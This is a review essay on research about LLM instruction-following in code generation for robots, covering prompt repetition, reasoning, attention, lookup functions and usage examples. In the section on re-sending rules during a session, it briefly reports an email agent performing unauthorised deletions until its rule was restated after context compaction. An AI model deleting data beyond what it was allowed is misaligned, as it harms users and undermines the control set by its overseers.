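*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) varied three additions to a prompt that don't concern the program itself: the output format (none, JSON or XML), the role given to the model, and a claim that the work was important or urgent. Each had three levels, which made 27 combinations, and five OpenAI models attempted 164 Python problems under each combination.

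With no additions to the prompt, GPT-4o mini solved 73.8% of the problems. It solved 82.9% when the only addition was a message about an emergency that put someone's job at risk. With a request for JSON, a senior developer role and a milder statement of the task's importance, it solved 73.2%, roughly the same as with no additions. The 82.9% is the best result with one addition and the 73.2% is the worst with three, so comparing them exaggerates the typical effect.

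To look for interference, Jadhav and colleagues added up the separate effects of the format, the role and the urgency, then compared the total with the actual result:

$$I = Y_{\text{actual}} - (Y_{\text{base}} + \Delta_f + \Delta_p + \Delta_u) = 73.2 - 85.4 = -12.2 \text{ points}.$$

All eight combinations of three constraints fell short of the prediction for GPT-4o mini. The paper interprets this as constraints interfering with each other, but their benefits may simply overlap. If JSON and urgency help with the same problems, using both would help less than the sum of their separate benefits. Overlap doesn't explain why JSON alone (79.3%) did better than JSON with the other two, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

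None of the combinations had much effect on GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. Jadhav and colleagues attribute this to better training in instruction-following, but GPT-4.1 mini lost about half its coding successes in Qi and colleagues' test. Both results make sense if the model is good at following instructions about how to package its code but bad at following rules about the code's length, keywords or method. Most of a robot's task constraints are of the second kind.

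### When the model reasons first

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and users can ask other models to do the same. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that this often made models worse at following instructions. On IFEval, a set of prompts with simple rules that a script can check, 13 of 14 models followed fewer rules when told to reason step by step. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

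Reasoning mainly hurt compliance with simple rules. A model would plan the content of its answer and overlook a word limit, or add something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that was supposed to have none. Reasoning helped with strict formats and awkward requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times.

Li and colleagues also measured the average attention weight on each rule's tokens while the model wrote its final answer. The weight was usually lower after reasoning, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it dropped most in the cases where reasoning had led the model to break a rule. Dilution would cause some drop, because reasoning lengthens the context. But if dilution were the main problem, longer reasoning should do more harm, and Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance.

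Qi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. The seven models they tested attended more to the rules when they failed maths problems than when they succeeded, especially near the end. But Qi and colleagues counted a wrong answer to the maths as a failure, whereas Li and colleagues counted a broken rule. Both results could hold if models break a rule when they attend to it too little and get the maths wrong when they attend to the rules too much. Qi and colleagues also measured attention differently, using only the last four layers and correcting for the rules' share of the context, which removes the effect of simple dilution.

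Neither group tested the effect of changing attention, so they can't show that attention caused the failures. A model that is already failing to solve a problem may attend to the rules because nothing else helps it find a solution.

Reasoning looks much better in a robotics experiment from *Navigating Task Complexity*, Dicke's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. In the experiment, 226 engineering students wrote instructions for a four-legged robot that had to visit three checkpoints on a grid without entering cells that contained obstacles. Dicke sent the same instructions to Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which answers directly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons first. According to software that checked the plans before any robot moved, Flash-Lite's plans led to a collision in 61.0% of cases and Pro's in 31.7%. Flash-Lite succeeded in 22.0% of cases and Pro in 51.5%.

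The two models also differed in ways other than reasoning, since Flash-Lite was small and cheap while Pro was newer and more powerful. Dicke also argues that the reasoning model tended to refuse rather than produce an unsafe plan. The evidence for this is weak on this task, where Pro refused in 5.1% of cases and Flash-Lite in 4.1%.

Pro did worse as the rules accumulated. Its success rate fell to 33.7% when it had to visit the checkpoints in order and never enter a cell twice, and to 22.0% when a fourth checkpoint was added. On that last task, refusals rose to 15.9%, and Pro produced a faulty plan in about 62% of cases. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Detailed instructions seemed to help, as Pro succeeded about 35% of the time when students spelled out the route and 15% when they only stated the goal.

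One explanation for these findings may be that reasoning helps more when a rule takes more work to apply. To avoid obstacles, a model has to compare every step of a route with the map, which it can do while reasoning. A ban on commas requires no such work, so reasoning helps little and can distract the model. By the same logic, reasoning should help a model keep a robot's combined speed below a limit or convert 15.5 cm to metres. It may help less with a rule such as "use only these functions", unless the model restates the rule just before it writes the code.

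The newest models in these comparisons date from autumn 2025, so it is unclear how much of this applies to the best models of late 2026. The effects are probably smaller now, since the strongest models tested were generally affected the least.

### Did dilution cause the pouring errors?

Dilution is a poor explanation for the invented sizes in the 2023 pouring experiment. The prompt and the programs were short, and a program normally sets the objects' sizes near its start. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a 20-token entry in a 1,500-token prompt would receive 1.3% of it at the start of the program and 1.2% if the model wrote a height 200 tokens later.

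Factual errors became rare in the second round, after Chen and Huang had added text to the prompt, which is further evidence that length was not the main problem.

Competition between similar entries is more plausible. The right height was one of about ten similar entries, and the worked example contained a competing value. If ten entries match a query equally well, the right one gets only a tenth of the attention that goes to the list, however short the prompt is. Nobody has tested this on the pouring task, though it would be easy. An engineer could cut the list to the two objects in use, then separately add several thousand tokens of irrelevant text to the original prompt. The shorter list should greatly reduce the errors if competition causes them, and the padding should increase them if dilution does. Nearly every program is already wrong, however, so an increase would show up only in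 the number of wrong values per program.

Dilution is a more plausible explanation in long agent sessions. An agent that reads sensor logs, error messages and its own earlier programs can easily add 100,000 tokens after the first message, and code that obeys a rule such as "never open the gripper above the beaker" contains no sign of the rule. Even then, the engineer should first check that the rule is still in the context, because compaction may have removed it.

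## Why repeating an instruction often fails, and when it works

When a program doesn't follow part of the prompt, the obvious remedy is to tell the model again. There are at least four ways to do this, and each helps the model differently. Suppose a model keeps getting the height of the 25 mL cylinder wrong, although the system prompt lists it as 15.5 cm.

| What the engineer does | Example | New information | New access |
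| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds general emphasis | "Treat everything above as fact" | None about the cylinder | None |
| Restates one fact or rule beside the request | "The 25 mL cylinder is 0.155 m tall" | Little or none (here, the conversion to metres) | The value is next to the request, away from similar entries |
| Duplicates the whole prompt | The full prompt, then the full prompt again | None | The model processes the second copy with the first already in its context |
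| Sends the rules again at each turn or stage | The list of rules at the top of every message | None, unless the rules had dropped out of the context | The rules stay close to the latest request |

Access here means the model's ability to connect a fact in its context with the request that makes it relevant.

### General emphasis

General emphasis doesn't specify a value or a step, so the model still has to find the right entry, convert the units and avoid copying from the worked example. This may be why Chen and Huang's general reminder failed, while their enriched prompt, which included two specific sentences, succeeded.

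Emphasis also depends on contrast. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), models named a word as their focus in up to 93% of cases when only that word was in capitals, but in only 11% to 13% when the whole sentence had uniform casing. Telling a model to respect the entire prompt is somewhat similar to uniform casing, because it doesn't emphasize any one constraint over the rest.

General emphasis might still work in another way, by making the model trust the prompt over its learned default. Bae and colleagues have some evidence on this from tests in which some prompts stated a false claim directly and others attributed it to an authority, such as the country's president. The table gives the share of answers that accepted the claim.

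| Claim in the prompt | Llama 3 1B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False capital, stated plainly | 47.7% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| False capital, announced by the president | 16.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| False medallist, stated plainly | 100% | 95.2% | 76.7% |
| False medallist, announced by the Olympic committee's president | 100% | 99.5% | 73.8% |

For claims about capitals, citing an authority made all three models less likely to accept the claim. The 8B model accepted it in four of 870 answers without the citation and in none with it. The results for medallists were mixed, but in those tests the announcement included a reason for the claim, a doping scandal, as well as an authority's backing.

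Both this test and the robot case added an assurance that something already in the prompt was true. But the capitals in the test were false and went against very strong defaults in the models, while the cylinder's height was true and any default for it was probably weak. Bae and colleagues also didn't try such assurances in their coding prompts. Their result shows that an assurance can fail against a strong default, but it doesn't show that this happened in the pouring experiment.

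Tests of newer models provide contrary evidence. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models questions about news events along with a passage that supported a false answer. In one prompt, they told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two disagreed. In another, they told the models to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or decline to answer. For events before the models' training cutoffs, the second prompt raised the share of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini and from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1.

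Neither prompt named a fact, so a general instruction about which source to trust can evidently override what a model learned in training. The size of the effect is somewhat misleading, since the first prompt explicitly favoured the model's own knowledge. The instruction also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy when the passage was true, from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer.

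Chen and Huang's sentence might therefore help a current model more than it did in 2023, if the problem is a learned default. It still wouldn't help the model find the right entry. Results from short test passages may also apply poorly to long prompts. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which assertive wording made models follow the context more in controlled tests but was almost unrelated to how they used real documents.

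### The whole prompt, twice

Duplicating the prompt works surprisingly well, although it looks even less promising than general emphasis because it adds no new words. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested it in February and March 2025 on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The experiment used five standard question sets, covering science, general knowledge and maths, and two list tasks created for the study. Three of the standard sets were multiple-choice, and each model took these twice, once with the question first and once with the options first. That made ten tests per model and 70 in all. When the models answered without reasoning, giving them the prompt twice significantly improved results on 47 tests and made no significant difference on the other 23.

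Leviathan and colleagues counted a difference as a win or loss if its p-value was below 0.1, which is a lenient threshold. If doubling had no effect, chance would produce about three or four wins and about as many losses in the 70 tests. They found 47 wins and no losses, which is far outside that range.

The largest reported gain came from a task in which the model had to give the 25th name in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Of the tasks tested, this one is also the most like looking up a cylinder's height. However, Leviathan and colleagues designed it to show the method's usefulness, so its gain is not typical. None of the tests involved writing code.

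The likely explanation is that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the list task, the model processes all 50 names before it reaches the question, so its representation of the 25th name can't reflect that the question is about that name. When the prompt is repeated, every name in the second copy comes after the first copy of the question. Likewise, in a doubled robot prompt, the second entry for the 25 mL cylinder comes after the first request to pour from it, so the model can process the height in that entry as something the program will need.

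Extra length alone doesn't produce the gain. When Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompts with full stops to the length of the doubled ones, accuracy did not improve.

Attention dilution can't explain the gain either, because doubling the prompt doubles everything that competes with the rule. For a 20-token rule in a 1,500-token prompt under uniform attention, the rule's share when the answer begins is

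$$\frac{20}{1500} = \frac{2 \times 20}{2 \times 1500} \approx 1.3\%.$$

The same holds when attention is not uniform. If each token in the second copy had the same attention score as the matching token in the first, the second copy would double both the rule's contribution to the softmax and the total it is divided by, so the rule's share of attention would stay the same. The benefit must therefore come from differences between the two copies, such as the information that tokens in the second copy have drawn from the first.

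Doubling the prompt does slow the rule's dilution as the model writes. After 1,000 tokens of output, the rule would make up 1.0% of the context (40/4,000) instead of 0.8% (20/2,500). This could matter a little in a long program, but not when the answer is a single name or letter, as it was in several of these tests.

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested the access explanation more directly by giving 21 small open models multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came last, which was about the same as with no passage. They could reproduce the answer options at least as well when the passage came last, so they had not lost the options.

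Ok and Lee then put the passage first again, which was the better order, and blocked the tokens of the answer options from attending to it. Accuracy fell to 42.5%. This is well below the 54.5% the models scored with the passage last, so part of the drop probably came from the blocking disrupting the models in other ways. The opposite experiment is more convincing. With the passage last, repeating the options after it raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%, which recovered more than half of the accuracy lost by changing the order.

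### Where the gain shrinks

Doubling helps much less when the model reasons before it answers. In 28 tests with step-by-step reasoning, Leviathan and colleagues found 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties for doubling. They point out that reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the question, so the model in effect makes its own second copy. Ok and Lee's results fit this, since reasoning cut the gap between their two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points.

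*Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when text questions were repeated for Qwen2.5-32B. The average gain was 3.1 points when the model had to answer directly and 0.7 when it was free to reason. For a related model that also takes images, repeating both the image and the question helped about equally either way, by 1.3 and 1.4 points. A model can copy a sentence from the prompt into its written reasoning, but it can't copy an image. Repetition may therefore still be worth trying when a robot prompt includes a camera image, even with a reasoning model, although the image tests covered only question answering.

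The effect also depends on which part of the prompt the engineer repeats. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) tested five models, repeating only the question three or five times. Some scores rose by up to 6 points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In the main arrangement, the question came after the passage, so the question's tokens could already draw on the whole passage. The access explanation therefore predicts little or no gain from repeating the question.

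They also put the question both before and after the passage, which let the passage's tokens draw on the question, much as in a doubled prompt. This didn't help either, which is harder to explain. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o mini scored 56% with this arrangement and 58% with the question only at the end. Both scores left plenty of room for improvement, so limited access to the question was apparently not what held the model back.

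Repeating a well-chosen part of the prompt can work almost as well as repeating all of it. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated about 15% of the tokens, chosen because they were hard to predict from the text before them. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 66.9% with the original prompts, 68.3% with the selected tokens repeated and 68.5% with everything repeated. These gains are far smaller than the gain on the list of names. Full repetition also lowered scores on two of the benchmarks, from 62.5% to 60.3% on MMLU and from 27.8% to 27.3% on MMLU-Pro.

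This suggests that restating a single fact beside the request can help. With the line "The 25 mL cylinder is 0.155 m tall", the model doesn't have to find the height among similar entries, and the line is much shorter than a second copy of the prompt. But the engineer has to know which fact the model is likely to get wrong. If the worked example gives a different height for the same object, the prompt will contain conflicting heights unless the engineer corrects the example.

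Repeating a word too many times can make a model less likely to produce it later. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, put up to 30 copies of a word at the start of a prompt and measured how likely the model was to produce that word next. Directly after the copies, the probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. One clause later, it typically rose at first and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 22% with 3 copies to 6.5% with 30. The drop appeared to some degree in all 13 models tested, none larger than 14 billion parameters.

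Wang tested single nouns, so the result is weak evidence about a rule that appears two or three times. Leviathan and colleagues often got substantially better results on the list tasks with three copies than with two. Still, Wang's result is a reason not to paste the same warning into a prompt thirty times.

### Sending the rules again during a session

In a long session, repeating an instruction can restore a rule that has dropped out of the context, as well as make an existing one easier for the model to retrieve. For example, restating the email agent's rule after compaction more than halved the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions. The benefit is less certain when the rules are still in the context.

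Tang compared two versions of a system in which one model wrote a design and another turned it into code. The second model received the design and the original constraints in one version, and only the design in the other. Claude Opus met 94.4% of the constraints either way. DeepSeek met 98.5% with the constraints re-sent and 95.8% without. Each version had only about a dozen runs, so a benefit of several points is still possible.

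Re-sending the constraints gave the model little new information here because the designs already described them in prose. Tang also attributes most violations in the main experiment to opposing habits, which repeating a rule does not remove.

A session can also contain the model's own earlier mistakes, which are worse than an old rule. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), a simulated user revealed the requirements of a task one at a time. The table shows average scores for coding, database, maths and function-calling tasks.

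| How the model got the requirements | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All in one prompt | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| The same pieces as in the conversation, joined in one prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, with a recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The recap repeated every requirement in the last message, but GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it got the same pieces in one prompt. The main difference was the earlier conversation, in which models often proposed solutions too early and then relied on them. Repeating the requirements leaves those solutions in the context, so the paper advises users to collect the requirements and start a new conversation. If a robot program uses the wrong height, starting again from a corrected prompt is probably safer than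 sending the right height after the faulty program.

Starting again isn't practical for an agent halfway through a job. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that each additional function a coding agent wrote was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of following a simple rule. After ten functions, the odds would be $0.944^{10} \approx 0.56$ times their starting value, so an agent that began with 90% compliance would be at about 83%. The decline was uneven, appeared in only two of three tasks, and came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. They recommend automatic reminders during the session and checks by other software.

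*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system that detects particular situations, such as an agent about to stop with tasks unfinished, and adds a short reminder just before the next call to the model. It does this rather than resend the whole system prompt every few turns, because most of the instructions are irrelevant at any given moment. It also limits each type of reminder so that it doesn't appear too often. A robot system could use the same method to restate a rule about the gripper only when the next step involves the gripper.

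At least with small models, it is better to have software supply these reminders than to ask the model for them. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B in conversations where the user added and withdrew constraints. The model's compliance fell from 88.7% in the first turn to 65.3% in the eighth. Asking it to list the current constraints before each answer made every measure worse. The lists it wrote before answering were correct only 0.3% of the time, because it left out rules, invented others and never recorded which ones the user had withdrawn.

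Even an accurate and specific reminder may not be enough. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), a second model checked each draft of a research proposal and sent a warning that named any constraint the draft had clearly violated. In 65.3% of cases, the checker named the same constraint again after the next draft. The warnings may still have helped, since there was no comparison with similar drafts that got no warning. But even with them, the models violated constraints they could recite.

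### What repetition can repair

These results suggest that repeating an instruction can help when the model fails to access it, but not when instructions conflict or are ambiguous. Some premises of this argument have much better support than others.

Repeating an instruction is based on the premise that a model can have a fact available and still fail to use it well because of where it appears. Ok and Lee's experiments strongly support this for small models, which could recite the options but did much worse when the passage came last. Shaier and colleagues' results show that even when the arrangement of the prompt restricts a model's access to information, that access is not always what limits its performance.

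The next premise is that a second copy of the prompt makes its information easier to access without adding any. The easier access follows from how attention works in these models, and a copy by definition adds no information. If both premises hold, doubling the prompt should help most when the model has to find something in material it processed before the question, and least when it can go back over the prompt as it reasons. Leviathan and colleagues found both patterns.

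The premise about conflicts is weaker. A second copy of a rule gives the model no new reason to follow it over a learned default, and Tang's results and the false capitals are consistent with that. If the model is already close to following the rule, better access to it might be enough, but none of these studies tested this by doubling a prompt that contradicted a learned default. *FutureBench* also shows that a general instruction about which source to prefer can settle a conflict. That instruction works by setting a priority, so the result doesn't show that repeating the disputed fact would also work.

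Repeating an ambiguous instruction generally doesn't clarify it. If "10 cm above the beaker" could mean above the rim or above the bench, the second copy could mean either too. Similarly, repeating a prompt that gives two radii for the same beaker doesn't show which is correct. The exception is a phrase that the prompt clarifies later. By the second copy, the model has already seen the clarification and can use it to interpret the phrase, but in that case the problem was access to the clarification rather than ambiguity.

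Almost all the evidence on doubling a prompt comes from short answers to questions. A robot program has to use several facts at different points and obey rules that are not visible in the code, so the benefit could be larger or smaller. An engineer could test this on the pouring task by comparing the original prompt with versions that add general emphasis, double the text, or pad it to the doubled length. Testing all four with the contradictions in the worked example left in, and again with them corrected, would take eight prompts.

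Twenty programs per prompt would be enough to detect a large effect. The count should include wrong dimensions as well as completed tasks. Running the prompts on a current model with reasoning on and off would also be useful. If doubling the prompt removes most of the wrong dimensions and padding it doesn't, poor access was probably the main cause. If the errors disappear only when the contradictions are removed, the models were misreading the prompt, and repeating it could not have helped.

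## Why functions, examples and specific instructions reduce errors

Unlike repeating a prompt, prompt enrichment usually reduces the work the model has to do. The clearest example is `get_object_dimensions`, the function that Chen and Huang added before their second round of pouring trials.

### What the lookup function takes over

The first-round program with the invented sizes set them directly:

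```python
cylinder_25mL_height = 0.065
cylinder_25mL_radius = 0.0125
```

A second-round program that follows the new worked example gets the sizes like this instead:

```python
cylinder_dims = lib.get_object_dimensions("graduated cylinder 25mL")
if cylinder_dims is not None:
    cylinder_25mL_radius = cylinder_dims[0]
    cylinder_25mL_height = cylinder_dims[1]
```

The table shows who does each part of the work.

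| Step | Without the function | With the function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the right entry among about ten | Model | Function |
| Copy the height and radius | Model | Function |
| Convert centimetres to metres | Model | Function, presumably |
| Ignore the sizes in the worked example | Model | No longer necessary |
| Write the object's name | Model | Model |

The name is the easiest part because it is already in the request. It appears as "25mL graduated cylinder" in the objective prompt and "graduated cylinder 25mL" in the list, so the model only has to reorder the words.

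The model also has fewer chances to make a mistake, because the pouring task needs four sizes but only two names. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each item right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all four sizes right in $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of programs and both names right in $0.9^2 = 81\%$. Names are probably easier to get right than sizes.

Imitating the worked example is also safer now, because its new lines work for any object in the list once the model changes the name.

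The remaining errors are mostly in the name. Any positive number is accepted as a height, but only about ten names are valid, so a mistake usually produces a name that doesn't exist, and the program later stops with a name error. A better version of the function would stop immediately and print the valid names.

Some mistakes still produce no error message. If the model leaves "graduated cylinder 100mL" in the call, it gets the dimensions of that cylinder instead of the one it needs. An error in the list also produces a wrong result. The model can also mix up the order of the values, because the function returns the radius first but `add_cylinder_to_workspace` takes the height first. A program that passes them on in the order it received them would register a cylinder 2.5 cm tall and 31 cm wide. The function also doesn't prevent physical errors, such as opening the gripper over the beaker.

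A model may not use the function at all. The Qwen2.5-Coder-7B program that never picked up the red cube also used a fixed height of 5 cm, although `get_object_pose` could return the cubes' sizes. Fu and colleagues then trained the model further, rewarding programs that worked in simulation. Its new stacking program requested both sizes and calculated the height from them. Stacking success rose from 4% to 44%. The fixed height was probably about right for those cubes, so most of the gain must have come from other improvements, such as picking up the cube first.

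### From lookups to whole actions

A ready-made function can do much more than look up a number. `pour`, for instance, replaces a whole sequence of movements. To measure how much models depend on such help, Fu and colleagues had 12 models write programs for seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. They ran 100 trials per task at each of several levels. At four of these, the model had a single attempt:

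| Level | Functions | Object positions | Usage examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | High-level | Exact, from the simulator | No |
| S2 | High-level | Estimated from camera data | No |
| S3 | Low-level | Estimated from camera data | Yes |
| S4 | Low-level | Estimated from camera data | No |

Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. The step from S2 to S3 is the most relevant here because it replaces the ready-made functions with their components. The drop at this step may understate how much the ready-made functions help, since the low-level functions at S3 came with usage examples and the high-level ones at S2 did not.

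At S2, a program can find a way to grip a cube by calling `sample_grasp_pose("red cube")`. At S3, it has to locate the cube in the camera image, pass the result to a grasp planner, convert the planner's output from camera coordinates to room coordinates, and calculate the joint angles that bring the gripper there. Gemini 3 Pro took an average of 9.6 seconds to write a cube-stacking program at S2 and 23.8 seconds at S3.

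A model can do the coordinate conversion, just as it can convert centimetres to metres, but it sometimes gets either one wrong, and the wrong answer is still a valid position. Fu and colleagues supplied functions for these conversions on one of their real robots. The functions were not strictly necessary, but without them the models almost always wrote their own and occasionally made mistakes.

With low-level functions and a single attempt, the best models succeeded a little over 30% of the time, while programs written by people succeeded 88.5% of the time. The comparison favours the people, who were seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of robot programming experience. They could also run and debug their programs until they worked reliably, which took less than a day for simple tasks and two to three weeks each for the hardest. The newest models tested date from late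 2025, so current ones may do better.

Most models improved when they could run their code, read the output and error messages, and try again. Adding camera images to the text made results worse, but adding written descriptions of what had changed in the scene helped. Gemini 3 Pro did better using low-level functions with those descriptions and several turns than using high-level functions in a single attempt.

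An agent that also combined programs from three models succeeded in 68.3% of trials. It wiped up the spill every time and stacked the cubes in 98% of trials, but passed an object between two arms in only 20% and never inserted the peg. Feedback can therefore make up for many missing functions, but not on every task.

### What ready-made functions leave out

Fu and colleagues object that high-level functions limit what a program can do and hide weak reasoning. The `pour` function, for example, takes only the container's name as input. If a user asks for half the liquid, the model has to build its own pouring movement or call `pour` and probably empty the cylinder.

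Low-level functions give the language model more room to improvise. One program it wrote for the spill task first had an image model point to the "brown spill". If that failed, the program searched the image for "stain" and then for "brown liquid". A fixed function that returns the spill's position would include these fallbacks only if its designer had thought of them.

The second problem affects how to interpret the pouring experiment. The second-round successes show that the models could call `pour` at the right point, but not that they could work out how to pour. This matters little to a laboratory that only needs pouring, but it matters to anyone who expects the same models to stir or shake a beaker without a function for it. For similar reasons, Fu and colleagues recommend testing models mainly on low-level functions.

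They also propose a compromise in which the models build the library. They collected the successful S3 programs from all 12 models and asked Gemini 3 Pro to find recurring functions that were not specific to one task. This produced nine functions, mostly for geometry, such as converting between coordinate systems.

Even a library like this can contain narrow assumptions. One of the nine functions selects grasps from above, which suits a cube on a table but not a drawer handle. In *How to Prompt Your Robot*, GPT-4 had no ready-made function for drawers and wrote the movement itself, including a suitable gripper angle. It opened a top drawer by its handle in 71% of trials and a middle drawer by its knob in 50%.

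### Showing how to call a function

Ready-made functions bring another difficulty, because the model has to learn from the prompt how to call them. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of explaining an unfamiliar function. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was given 1,670 unfinished Python programs, each of which needed a new or recently changed library function. The task descriptions did not name the function, and the model had already failed each task three times without help.

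| Information in the prompt | Tasks passed |
| --- | --- |
| Prose description of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

A usage example shows the function's name, its arguments and their format as code. With no information about the function, the model chose the wrong one or avoided the right one in 83.1% of tasks, and giving it only the name cut this to 41.9%. The prose descriptions probably did so badly because they explained how a function worked without showing how to call it, so the 3.2% figure doesn't mean that prose is useless alongside a name and parameters.

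The 67.2% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the model that generated the tasks had seen the same usage examples. Scores were lower with fresh examples, but the main findings held. The tests checked how each program used the function, not whether the whole program was correct. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is small and old, but five other models with up to 32 billion parameters also did better with examples than with function names and parameters.

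Adding a function's name and parameters to the examples raised the pass rate from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions that had changed, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new ones. If a function resembles one the model already knows, an example may not make the difference obvious, so the prompt should state it.

More documentation can also lead to more errors. When a search program picked five passages from a large collection, the pass rate with all four kinds of information fell from 71.4% to 51.0%, partly because the search sometimes missed the right function. But even when the search found the function, the model did 6.4 points worse than when it got that function's documentation directly. The search may have returned only part of the documentation, or the other passages may have distracted the model.

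### When models copy too much

Usage examples can reduce errors, but models may copy them too literally. The program printed in Chen and Huang's paper contains a radius that also appears in the worked example. Song and colleagues found that a similar solved problem helped GPT-5.4 but also led it to reuse the old solution more often.

The difference may be where the correct values appear. In a sample task from Liu and colleagues, the program sets the values for an audio filter just above the gap the model has to fill. The model can take the form of the call from the example and the values from those lines. In the pouring prompt, the wrong sizes in the worked example appeared closer to the request than the list of correct sizes did.

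An example is therefore safest when it contains only what the model should copy, such as import lines, function names and the order of arguments. Chen and Huang's revised example nearly meets this standard because it replaces the numbers with a lookup. It still names the wrong objects, but the correct names are in the request.

### Stating rules and steps

Examples convey rules less well. *How to Prompt Your Robot* tested this with three versions of Google's PaLM 2, an older model. The models planned sorting tasks for a robot with one arm and a robot with two. The two-arm robot had an extra constraint. Each arm could reach only the nearest bin, so it had to hand an object to the other arm to move it to the other side.

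| Model | One arm, examples only | One arm, examples and instructions | Two arms, examples only | Two arms, examples and instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 2-L | 83% | 89% | 72% | 93% |
| Instruct-PaLM 2-L | 82% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| PaLM 2-S* (Code) | 78% | 82% | 50% | 64% |

Written instructions added 12 to 21 points for the two-arm robot. For the one-arm robot, they added 6 points at most, and one model did slightly worse with them. This suggests that instructions are most useful when the task has a constraint that examples show but don't state. Instructions alone did worse than examples alone in all six comparisons, so they work better when added to examples than when replacing them.

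In the guide's experiments, models also wrote a comment after each action, recording the robot's position and what it was holding. In a task where the robot had to stand in front of a bin before using it, these comments raised GPT-4's success rate from 30% to 74% when the prompt had both examples and instructions. Even when a model has the rule, it can lose track of whether the robot is in the right place, and the comments make that information easy to find.

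*RoboInspector* tested how much detail a request needs. Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote programs from three versions of each request, with 50 trials per model and version. One version gave only an action, such as "throw the rubbish". Another added the purpose, such as "drop the rubbish into the bin". The most detailed version also added a condition, such as the limits of the robot's workspace.

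| Task | Action only | With purpose | With purpose and condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put rubbish in a bin | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Slide a block to a target | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Change a clock | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Remove a light bulb | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The figures are success rates, each averaged over 400 trials, so the gains from the shortest request to the longest are unlikely to be due to chance. But these results are little evidence about forgetting, because the shorter requests leave out information, such as the bin in "Throw the rubbish". The sample request with a condition also includes the steps of grasping the rubbish and placing it in the bin, so the clearer steps may have helped as much as the workspace limits.

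Even someone who writes a more detailed request can't anticipate every mistake. When the researchers gave a model its failed program and a description of what had gone wrong, success improved by up to 35%.

General instructions to be careful had less effect in Fu and colleagues' tests. They told their agent to act as an experienced debugger, assume nothing without evidence and fix every bug. Average success fell from 68.3% to 65.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The longer prompt contained general advice on checking work but no new facts about the tasks.

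### A robot language with little training data

General guidance can work if it describes how to write the code. Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) tested this in *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* with PLAYFUL, a rare language for robot behaviour. A PLAYFUL script lists rules, such as "look at the ball while it is in view", whereas an ordinary Python program lists steps in order. The robot evaluates all the rules continuously, and if two need its head at the same time, the one with the higher priority controls it.

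Berenz and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a description of the language, a tutorial and a reference for the functions of Pepper, a humanoid robot. The model had to write two behaviours, one that greets visitors and one that guards a location, along with the Python functions that the scripts call.

With this documentation alone, the model produced working programs, but it put much of the decision-making in the Python functions instead of the script, where a reader would look for it. It never used `targeting`, the keyword that links a rule to a particular object. Berenz and colleagues attribute this to training mostly on languages in which programs are written as step-by-step instructions.

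An expert then wrote a set of guidelines. One says that the script must fully describe the behaviour, and another that safety constraints must be visible in the script. With these in the prompt, the model put much more of the logic where it belonged. The researchers counted elements such as conditions and priorities in each part of the code:

$$\text{without guidelines: } \frac{40}{41} \approx 1.0, \qquad \text{with guidelines: } \frac{76}{19} = 4.0.$$

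The top number is the count of elements in the scripts, and the bottom number is the count in Python. The guidelines made the programs easier to read and reuse, but both sets of programs worked, so the results don't show that the robot behaved better.

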